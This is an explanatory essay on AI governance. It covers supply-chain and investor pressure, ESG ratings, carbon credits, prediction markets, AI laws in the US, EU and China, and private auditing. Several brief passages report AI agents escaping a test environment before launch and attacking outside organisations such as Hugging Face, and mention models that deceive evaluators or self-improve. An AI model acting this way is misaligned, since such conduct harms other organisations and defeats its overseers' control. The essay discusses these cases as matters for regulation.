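The chain of pressure could fail at ASML, as some invented figures show. Suppose TSMC earns $2 billion from the developer and would lose $50 billion without ASML's machines. It should drop the developer if it sees more than a 4% chance that ASML will cut it off. But suppose that cutting off TSMC would cost ASML $10 billion in sales, while angry pension funds could cost it only $1 billion. ASML would then keep selling, and its threat would give TSMC no reason to drop the developer. In Barrett's climate model, too, threats are hard to believe when they would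 hurt whoever carries them out.

The pension funds' threat may well be the weakest. When a fund sells its ASML shares, another investor buys them, so ASML loses money directly only if it needs to issue new shares. A profitable company can pay for much of its research from sales instead.

Pension funds have good reason to care, because they own shares in many companies. A fund that owned both businesses in the herder game would lose 10 if one grabbed while the other held back, so it would want both to hold back. It would care less about harm to people or companies outside its portfolio.

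Rönn cites Normative, the carbon-accounting company he founded, as evidence that pressure can travel along a supply chain. Its clients invited an average of 19 suppliers each to manage their emissions on its platform. But this figure doesn't show whether the suppliers cut their emissions, and Normative benefits when more companies join. On Clearer Thinking, Rönn compared each essential supplier to a voter who can reject a project, but said suppliers would need to know much more about where their products end up.

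### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors already use scores somewhat like the one Rönn proposes. ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental and social records and their governance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the two sets of ratings move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation for credit ratings is 0.99.

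Rönn blames the agencies' disagreement on arbitrary weights, noting that one agency, Sustainalytics, gives greenhouse gas emissions 24 times as much weight as another, Refinitiv. Berg and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, reconstructing each agency's formula, and calculating how much each kind of difference contributed to the disagreement.

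| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Agencies measure the same thing differently | 56% |
| Agencies cover different things | 38% |
| Agencies use different weights | 6% |

For example, one agency may judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, while another counts lawsuits. The researchers also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to rate it well in every category.

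Rönn's survey of values would therefore mainly help settle the weights, which matter least. Betting could help more with measurement, because all traders betting on BigOil's emissions would win or lose by the same published figure. But someone would still have to choose that figure, and the several competing markets Rönn wants could each choose a different one.

He said on The Jim Rutt Show that it would be a healthy sign if these markets arrived at similar scores, as bookmakers arrive at similar odds. Rutt replied that bookmakers agree because gamblers can make a sure profit from any difference by betting with both. Two markets that weigh privacy against terrorism differently offer no such profit. ESG rating agencies have competed for decades without converging, which supports Rutt's point.

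Credit rating agencies agree with each other much more, partly because a default is a fairly clear event. Traders might likewise agree on a single forecast, such as the chance that a company's model will break into someone else's computers, even if they never agreed on an overall score. A chipmaker could act on that forecast without needing a formula that also accounts for carbon emissions and freedom.

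Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that ESG ratings contain some useful information even though raters disagree. They oppose standardising the ratings because companies could manipulate a fixed measure more easily. Rönn adds that existing ratings reward policies and promises more than results, which he thinks helps explain how the electric carmaker Tesla could score below the oil company Shell.

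### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks can pressure companies that ignore their ratings by refusing to lend to them. In 2021 a group of banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations support. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members aimed to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050.

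A bank that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had 18 months to set its first targets for the emissions it financed, and another 12 months to produce a plan for meeting them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UNEP FI publishes Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024). Each bank wrote its own targets, much as governments write their own pledges under the Paris Agreement. In October 2024 the alliance's UN sponsor reported that most members were taking significant steps towards their goals.

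Members began to leave after Donald Trump won the American presidential election the following month, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep its remaining members by giving banks more flexibility in setting targets (Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025)). According to the trade site CeFPro Connect, the new guidance relaxed the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming, and the departures spread to large Canadian, British and Swiss banks. UBS (2025), a founding member, left in August and said its ambition to lead on sustainability was unchanged. The alliance closed on 3 October after a vote by its members. An insurers' group had made a similar move in 2024, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking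 alliance ceases operations* (2025).

The alliance seems to have had only a limited effect on lending even before it closed. Later that month, *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, reported that none of the banks it assessed had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and that 61% had no policy giving high-emitting clients an incentive to change. These findings cannot show what the same banks would have done without the alliance. Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) reports a more hopeful view, that banks are shifting towards clean energy anyway. The alliance's guidance remains available to any bank.

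### When investors go to court

Asset managers, which invest other people's savings, faced a more direct legal attack. Texas and other Republican-led states sued the giants BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production and raise energy prices. The Trump administration supported the suit. The states' case relied partly on the funds' ownership of many companies, which also gives them a reason to care about externalities.

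Vanguard settled with 13 states in February 2026 for $29.5 million. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), Vanguard promised not to direct companies' strategies through its shares, threaten to withdraw its investments to influence companies, or nominate directors. Rönn's chain relies on this kind of threat to withdraw investment. The settlement does not establish that Vanguard broke the law, but other funds can see what it cost to end the dispute.

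BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the suit, arguing that the path from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). If they are right, investors may also have less power over distant companies than Rönn hopes. In November a federal judge narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska pursue claims on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

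A fund that sells its shares for its own reasons runs less legal risk than a group that agrees to shun the same company. Rönn's fourth step falls in between, because nobody signs an agreement but everyone knows that others will punish a company for dealing with a low scorer. A hostile prosecutor could call that a boycott. Like the AI developers who want to slow down together, investors might need a law that permits them to cooperate.

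Investors would also need to be willing to cut off a careless developer, and those that profit from the growth of AI are less likely to do so. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that BlackRock has won back the favour of Texas's Republican leaders while putting millions into data centres and the gas plants that power them.

### Buying a better record

A company under pressure over its emissions can also buy carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of emissions that somebody else avoided or removed, for instance by protecting a forest. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. If the forest's owner never intended to cut it down, the credit represents no reduction.

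*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies that compared carbon credit projects with a credible benchmark, such as similar land outside the project. The studies covered 2,346 projects and almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The researchers estimate that less than 16% of these credits represented real emission reductions.

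| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction found |
| Improved forest management | No significant reduction found |

Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 average credits to offset them. Even if 16% of the credited cuts are real, others have cut only 16 tonnes, so the company is still responsible for 84 tonnes while claiming none. If buying the credits led it to drop a plan to cut its own emissions by 20 tonnes, total emissions are higher than if it had bought no credits.

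Projects must pass an outside audit before they can sell credits, but Probst and colleagues found that the rules often let developers choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions. Buyers have little reason to object, because a company that wants to advertise low emissions benefits as much from a worthless credit as from a real one, as long as the public cannot tell them apart.

These results are not specific to voluntary markets. Many of the credits analysed came from schemes under the Kyoto Protocol, and governments could use them to meet binding targets. The projects studied may also not be typical of the rest. Malte Toetzke, one of the researchers, would limit credits to projects that are hard to finance in any other way, according to his university (TUM, 2024). That would make credits more expensive and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions. A mandatory carbon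 price avoids much of the problem because it applies to emissions that officials can measure.

### Can traders forecast a disaster?

A reputational market would depend on answers to similar questions about what a company caused. Rutt asked how anyone could prove that OpenAI's model had contributed to a terrorist attack, when the attackers might have used several models and learned little from any of them. Rönn suggested that police might find the conversations on a suspect's computer, and expected better methods to develop with practice. Such conversations would settle some cases, but a record of an attacker asking for help doesn't show whether he would have failed without it.

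Rönn has a more detailed proposal for dealing with companies that hide information. Traders would vote on which information would most change their forecasts, such as an audited emissions report. A company that published it would get a temporary boost to its score, and one that refused would lose more and more points as the date for settling the bet approached. Traders could also bet on whether the company would disclose enough. Rutt proposed refunding the main bet if the company did not.

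These rewards could work well for ordinary information. Companies with good news would publish it, and traders would then suspect those that stayed silent. But a company with something terrible to hide will accept the penalty for silence if the truth would harm it more. The boost could also repeat the fault Rönn sees in ESG ratings by rewarding companies for producing reports. False reports would be worse than silence, so someone independent has to check them. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which would have settled a bet on whether they would do so. If the admission had threatened its supply of chips, the company would have had more reason to keep quiet.

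Rönn trusts the forecasts partly because, he says, betting markets did better than the polls in the 2024 American presidential election. An election is an unusually easy subject for a betting market because it attracts many traders, takes place on a known date and has an official result. Ten questions a year about each of 1,000 companies would make 10,000 questions, and most would interest hardly anyone. A sponsor could pay people to trade, but would then have some influence over which questions got good answers.

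Thin trading is especially harmful when the risk is small. Suppose a "yes" ticket pays $1 if a company's AI causes a disaster within a year, and a "no" ticket pays $1 if it does not. If savings accounts pay 4% interest, even a trader who is certain that there will be no disaster should pay no more than 96 cents for a "no" ticket. The "yes" price can therefore stay near 4 cents, which looks like a 4% risk, even if no trader believes there is any danger. If the disaster would cause the loss of 100,000 years of healthy life, this false 4% would add 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the company's score, more than three times BigOil's total.

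A rival could exploit this weakness by spending $50,000 on a million "yes" tickets at 5 cents each. If the true risk is 1%, traders who sell it those tickets have to put up $950,000 and can expect to gain $40,000, or 4.2%, hardly more than a savings account would pay. In a market with many patient investors, traders might sell anyway, and paying interest on the stakes would encourage them. But the rival would risk only $50,000 for a chance to cut its competitor off from chips. Rönn's disclosure rewards don't address this problem, and competing markets help only if the rival cannot afford to manipulate them all.

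Another problem is that a ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, so traders would pay nothing for it, however high the risk. Tickets on disasters that leave survivors would pay out, but it could take decades to learn whether the traders' forecasts were any good. As with nuclear war, many years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Traders could bet instead on smaller incidents that happen more often, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment. Such bets would settle within months, and a chipmaker could use the forecasts when deciding whom to supply. The forecasts would be less informative about unprecedented disasters, and someone other than the developer would still have to find and record the incidents.

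## AI law: states, national governments and the European Union

Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to report serious safety incidents to the state of California. New York, Illinois, the European Union and China have also adopted binding rules for advanced AI, while the US Congress is still debating its own. Most of these laws treat the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a rough measure of how capable it is.

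| | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering them in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model. Above the line, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, and report incidents | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
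| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the biggest spenders | Much the same, plus outside assessment | Commerce Department and private assessors | $1 million per violation per day |
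| China, generative AI measures | Companies offering services to the public | Security assessment and filing, often before launch | Cyberspace regulator | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

As in the herder game, a fine deters only if it outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion would gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, so cheating would be unprofitable if the chance of a full fine exceeded about 8%. In California a single violation costs at most $1 million, so cheating would be profitable even if the state always found out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine would exceed the gain after 50 days.

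### Why the EU postponed part of its law

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market.

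The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

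Fear of falling behind explains part of the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules endangered Europe's competitiveness. But the Commission also had a practical reason: standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to show compliance.

The EU relaxed rules that mostly burden companies using AI or building it into products, but it did not postpone the duties for the most capable models. This suggests that it worried more about slow adoption than about losing the race to build those models. Another possible explanation is that most frontier developers are American, so European governments had less reason to spare them.

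### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and assess the risks of using their models internally. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds regular outside audits.

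Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the three laws have substantially identical rules on what developers must publish. He thinks light requirements were right for a first law, but notes that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document with almost no substance. xAI has published a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

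Governor Gavin Newsom wants California to go much further. His advisers' recommendations, released in November 2026, would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refused to act, cut the deadline for critical incident reports to 48 hours, and allow limits on the use of AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

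### Attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

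President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

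He seems right about the law, but federal pressure can work without formal preemption. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Utah, a bill much like California's cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in his party's primary.

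The federal government has intervened in AI despite Congress's inaction. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He cannot say whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials improvised it under laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

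### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national law the same month. Their draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After heavy criticism, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July.

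The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of AI developers. Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would publish reports on its models and report critical incidents. Those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. The top tier, with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, would face continuing outside assessment.

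The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

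Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft bill, with similar duties and a similar definition of catastrophe but a weaker emergency power, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. These limits would protect developers from another improvised ban like the one on Fable 5, but they would also make it slower to halt a model, which could matter if the model were already attacking other computers.

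The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate they would normally need at least four Republicans to end debate. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several proposals but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

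The election also strengthened the states' position. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, she may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

### A floor or a ceiling

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as incident reporting. Trahan's November version would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place.

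The table shows how soon a state would receive a report of a critical incident if Congress gave developers five days to file it and federal officials passed it on immediately.

| State's own deadline | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 5 days |
| 15 days, as in California now | 5 days | 5 days |
| 48 hours, as California's advisers propose | 48 hours | 5 days |

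A federal floor and a federal ceiling would both stop a race to the bottom among states, because no state could attract companies by going below the federal rule. They differ only for states that want to be stricter than Congress, because only a floor would allow it. For example, if a model escaped on a Monday morning, California would hear about it by Wednesday under a floor, but perhaps not until Saturday under a ceiling.

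Two rules can be hard to compare when they differ in more than their deadlines. For example, a state might require a report within 48 hours but only if someone was hurt, while federal law might allow five days but also cover near misses. Neither rule is clearly stricter. Congress could let both apply, or let a court or agency decide which protects people more.

A federal floor also gives the strictest large state influence over the whole country. A company that must report to California within two days has little reason to wait until the fifth day to tell the federal government. That state's testing rules also have effects nationwide, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere.

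### Many rule-makers or one?

At a debate in December 2026, Fiefia defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and show Congress what works (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The federal bills lend his argument some support. Bullock reports that the June draft copied parts of California's law almost word for word, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that it expanded Illinois's idea of outside audits. But lawmakers copied these rules before anyone could know whether they worked, and Illinois's audits had not started. So far the states have provided more evidence about which rules legislatures will pass than about which rules make AI safer.

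State laws also insure against a bad national one. If Congress passes a weak law with a ceiling, the mistake applies everywhere until Congress corrects it. Fiefia objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the FRONTIER Act but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, the old rules could lapse while officials were still writing the new ones.

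The technology industry objects to having many rule-makers mainly because of the cost. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group assumes would come from faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to comply with 50 sets of rules.

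Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, has a better argument about conflicting rules. Some laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. States may also define the same AI product differently. He thinks small companies would suffer most and might withdraw from some states.

These are real problems for chatbots and consumer services, but they are weak arguments against the frontier safety laws, because those laws closely resemble one another and exempt small companies from their heaviest duties. A developer that already publishes a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York.

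The case for a national rule is stronger for catastrophic risks, because a model trained in one state can be used to attack computers in all the others. A state that regulates lightly collects the taxes and jobs but bears only part of the damage. Even Fiefia would leave such risks to the federal government and have states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. A national minimum standard that states could exceed would address the harm to other states while keeping some of the insurance that separate state laws provide, though companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules.

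### China's rules for public services

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says that some of these companies must pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch. They must then control content and label what their AI generates. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, so the rules also affect development.

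China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists some of the dangers that worry American developers, including models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check for safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to ongoing access inside a company.

Under a rule for services offered to the public, officials know whom to hold responsible. The rule is less useful against a model that escapes before launch, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may not clearly count as offering a service. The developer also cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

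### Does regulation lose the race?

Many politicians and companies claim that a country that regulates AI will fall behind one that does not. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it.

He first argues that deregulation cannot give a country a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread too fast. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Next, he argues that good rules often help innovation, since companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Finally, he thinks deregulation makes a country less secure even if it gains time, because it gives more people access to tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and encourages developers to build systems they cannot control.

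The shrinking gap can also support his opponents' case, because if China is only a few weeks behind, even a short delay could let it take the lead. Abiri answers that such a lead would not last. This is persuasive unless the first country to reach some level of capability could prevent others from catching up, in which case a few weeks might matter a great deal. Nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold.

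In *How — and who — should govern AI?*, Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites Europe as evidence that regulation slows a country down. She argues that the AI Act's focus on risk limited European companies' ability to build frontier models, slowed adoption and discouraged American companies from offering products there. But Europe was already behind when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, almost two years before the Act became law, so the Act cannot have caused the initial lag. It may have made things worse, especially for companies deciding whether to launch in Europe.

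China requires some companies to pass official checks before launch, yet it has produced strong competitors to American models. American developers have also kept releasing more capable models since California's law took effect. Neither case proves that strict rules are harmless, because China's rules were not designed to slow frontier training and California's law requires little more than disclosure. The French manufacturers that cut emissions without losing output are also encouraging, but they were not in a race that might have a single winner.

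How much a rule slows developers depends on its terms. If a country leads by six months and a safety report takes its developers a week, the report hardly affects the race. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up half of that lead. He combines his proposals to slow development with tighter limits on chip sales to China, meant to preserve the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals partly by their aim of preserving that lead.

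### Slow revision and outdated thresholds

Polyakova also argues that legislators cannot foresee what AI will be able to do, so their rules are out of date almost as soon as they pass. California's attempt to give itself the power to shut down AI systems shows how slow the process can be. Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he revived the idea in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours fears that AI could be doing nearly all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027. Even if that happened a year later, the law would have been in force for less than a year.

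Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes two faster ways for the state to enact a law. An urgency law takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so its sponsors may have to weaken it. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. Companies could then challenge the law in court as a violation of free speech or due process, or as an attempt to regulate beyond the state's borders.

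Thresholds based on training compute go out of date when developers find methods that need less compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a new technique cuts this to a quarter. An equally dangerous model would then take only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American thresholds but still above the European one. Developers can also improve a model's performance without much extra training compute, either by training it on a larger model's answers or by letting it reason for longer when people use it.

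Officials' power to change the thresholds varies. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can bring individual models below it under the rules. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year, but according to JD Supra it can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to its July summary, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Officials could exempt developers of models that turned out to be harmless, but Congress would have to act if smaller models became dangerous. A threshold based on spending could also miss dangerous models, because a cheaper technique lowers a developer's costs.

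### Expertise and capture

Bullock thinks Illinois has only a fraction of the federal government's capacity to regulate a complicated industry, and the state's law does not explicitly let officials fill in the details. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules but may lack the expertise and legal reach to supervise software companies in California. The US Commerce Department has decades of experience writing such regulations, and Bullock argues that it should start building expertise in AI now because it cannot do so in the middle of a crisis.

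Expertise helps only if officials want to use it. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. If a federal ceiling had removed the state laws, an unwilling department could leave the whole country with unenforced rules.

The companies are the easiest source of expertise, but they have an interest in the result. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. The same could happen to Newsom's recommendations. When Becerra welcomed them, he named most of the main ideas but not the limit on using AI to develop AI, which Wiblin considers the most important.

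In Texas, small oil companies obtained favourable quotas because the state needed their support. In AI, the largest companies have more influence, and they may prefer rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. The spending and revenue thresholds limit this danger by exempting most small developers from the expensive duties. Large companies can still shape the rules in other ways. For example, Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before the government could halt a model.

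## Private auditors and insurers under public rules

A government that lacks the expertise to inspect AI developers can set the goal and leave the inspection to private specialists. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Developers would have to hire a licensed private regulator, and the regulators would compete for clients.

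### How a regulatory market would work

1. The government chooses an outcome, either a measurable target or a principle. For banks, it might be a minimum level of access to credit for consumers.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, once they show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each company covered by the rules buys the services of one of them.
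4. The private regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, checks whether the company meets them and penalises violations.
5. The government measures the results, and withdraws the licence of any private regulator whose clients fall short.

Clark and Hadfield hope that competition will attract money and talent to inventing better inspection methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their idea, adds that AI agents may soon let small teams do far more inspection than they can today. The best way to use such agents is hard to know in advance, which is a reason to let several organisations experiment.

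Competition could also reward leniency, because developers may prefer the least demanding private regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. They accept that the threat has to be realistic and that the government would still need enough expertise to judge results. Results such as bank loans are easy to judge, but it is much harder to judge how well a regulator prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials, like the traders in Rönn's market, might therefore have to judge by smaller incidents.

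*Both eyes open* (2023), which models the market as a game, warns against the government paying private regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Suppose the government pays $10 million for each catch, and thorough checks cost a regulator $2 million. Companies learn which regulators are thorough and behave safely only under those. Neither thorough nor lax regulators then catch anyone, but only the thorough ones lose $2 million.

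The paper recommends paying every private regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. If the payment is $10 million and thorough checks cost $2 million, a thorough regulator keeps $8 million. A lax one keeps the full $10 million unless the government discovers what it missed, so being thorough is more profitable only if the government does so more than 20% of the time. The government therefore needs to do some checking itself, even in a private market.

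### California's voluntary audits

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

The first, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a developer pay an auditor market rates but forbids payment that depends on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

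An early version offered developers much more in return for an audit. California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "powerful affirmative defense". Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

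The presumption would have encouraged developers to volunteer for audits, but it would also have made a careless auditor's certificate valuable. Without the presumption, a developer that expects a bad result has little reason to commission an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have made protection even easier to get. Developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report could have avoided liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly.

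California's second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from auditing their own work or a company in which they have a financial interest. Their reports must describe what they could not examine. The agency can investigate complaints and can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

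Auditors applying for registration describe their qualifications and methods, and the state publishes the information with a notice that it does not endorse any of them, so registration does not show that an auditor is good. The legislature also relaxed one of the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

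### Illinois's compulsory audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes annual independent audits compulsory from January 2028 for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

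The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with trade secrets and security details removed. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the auditor did its job.

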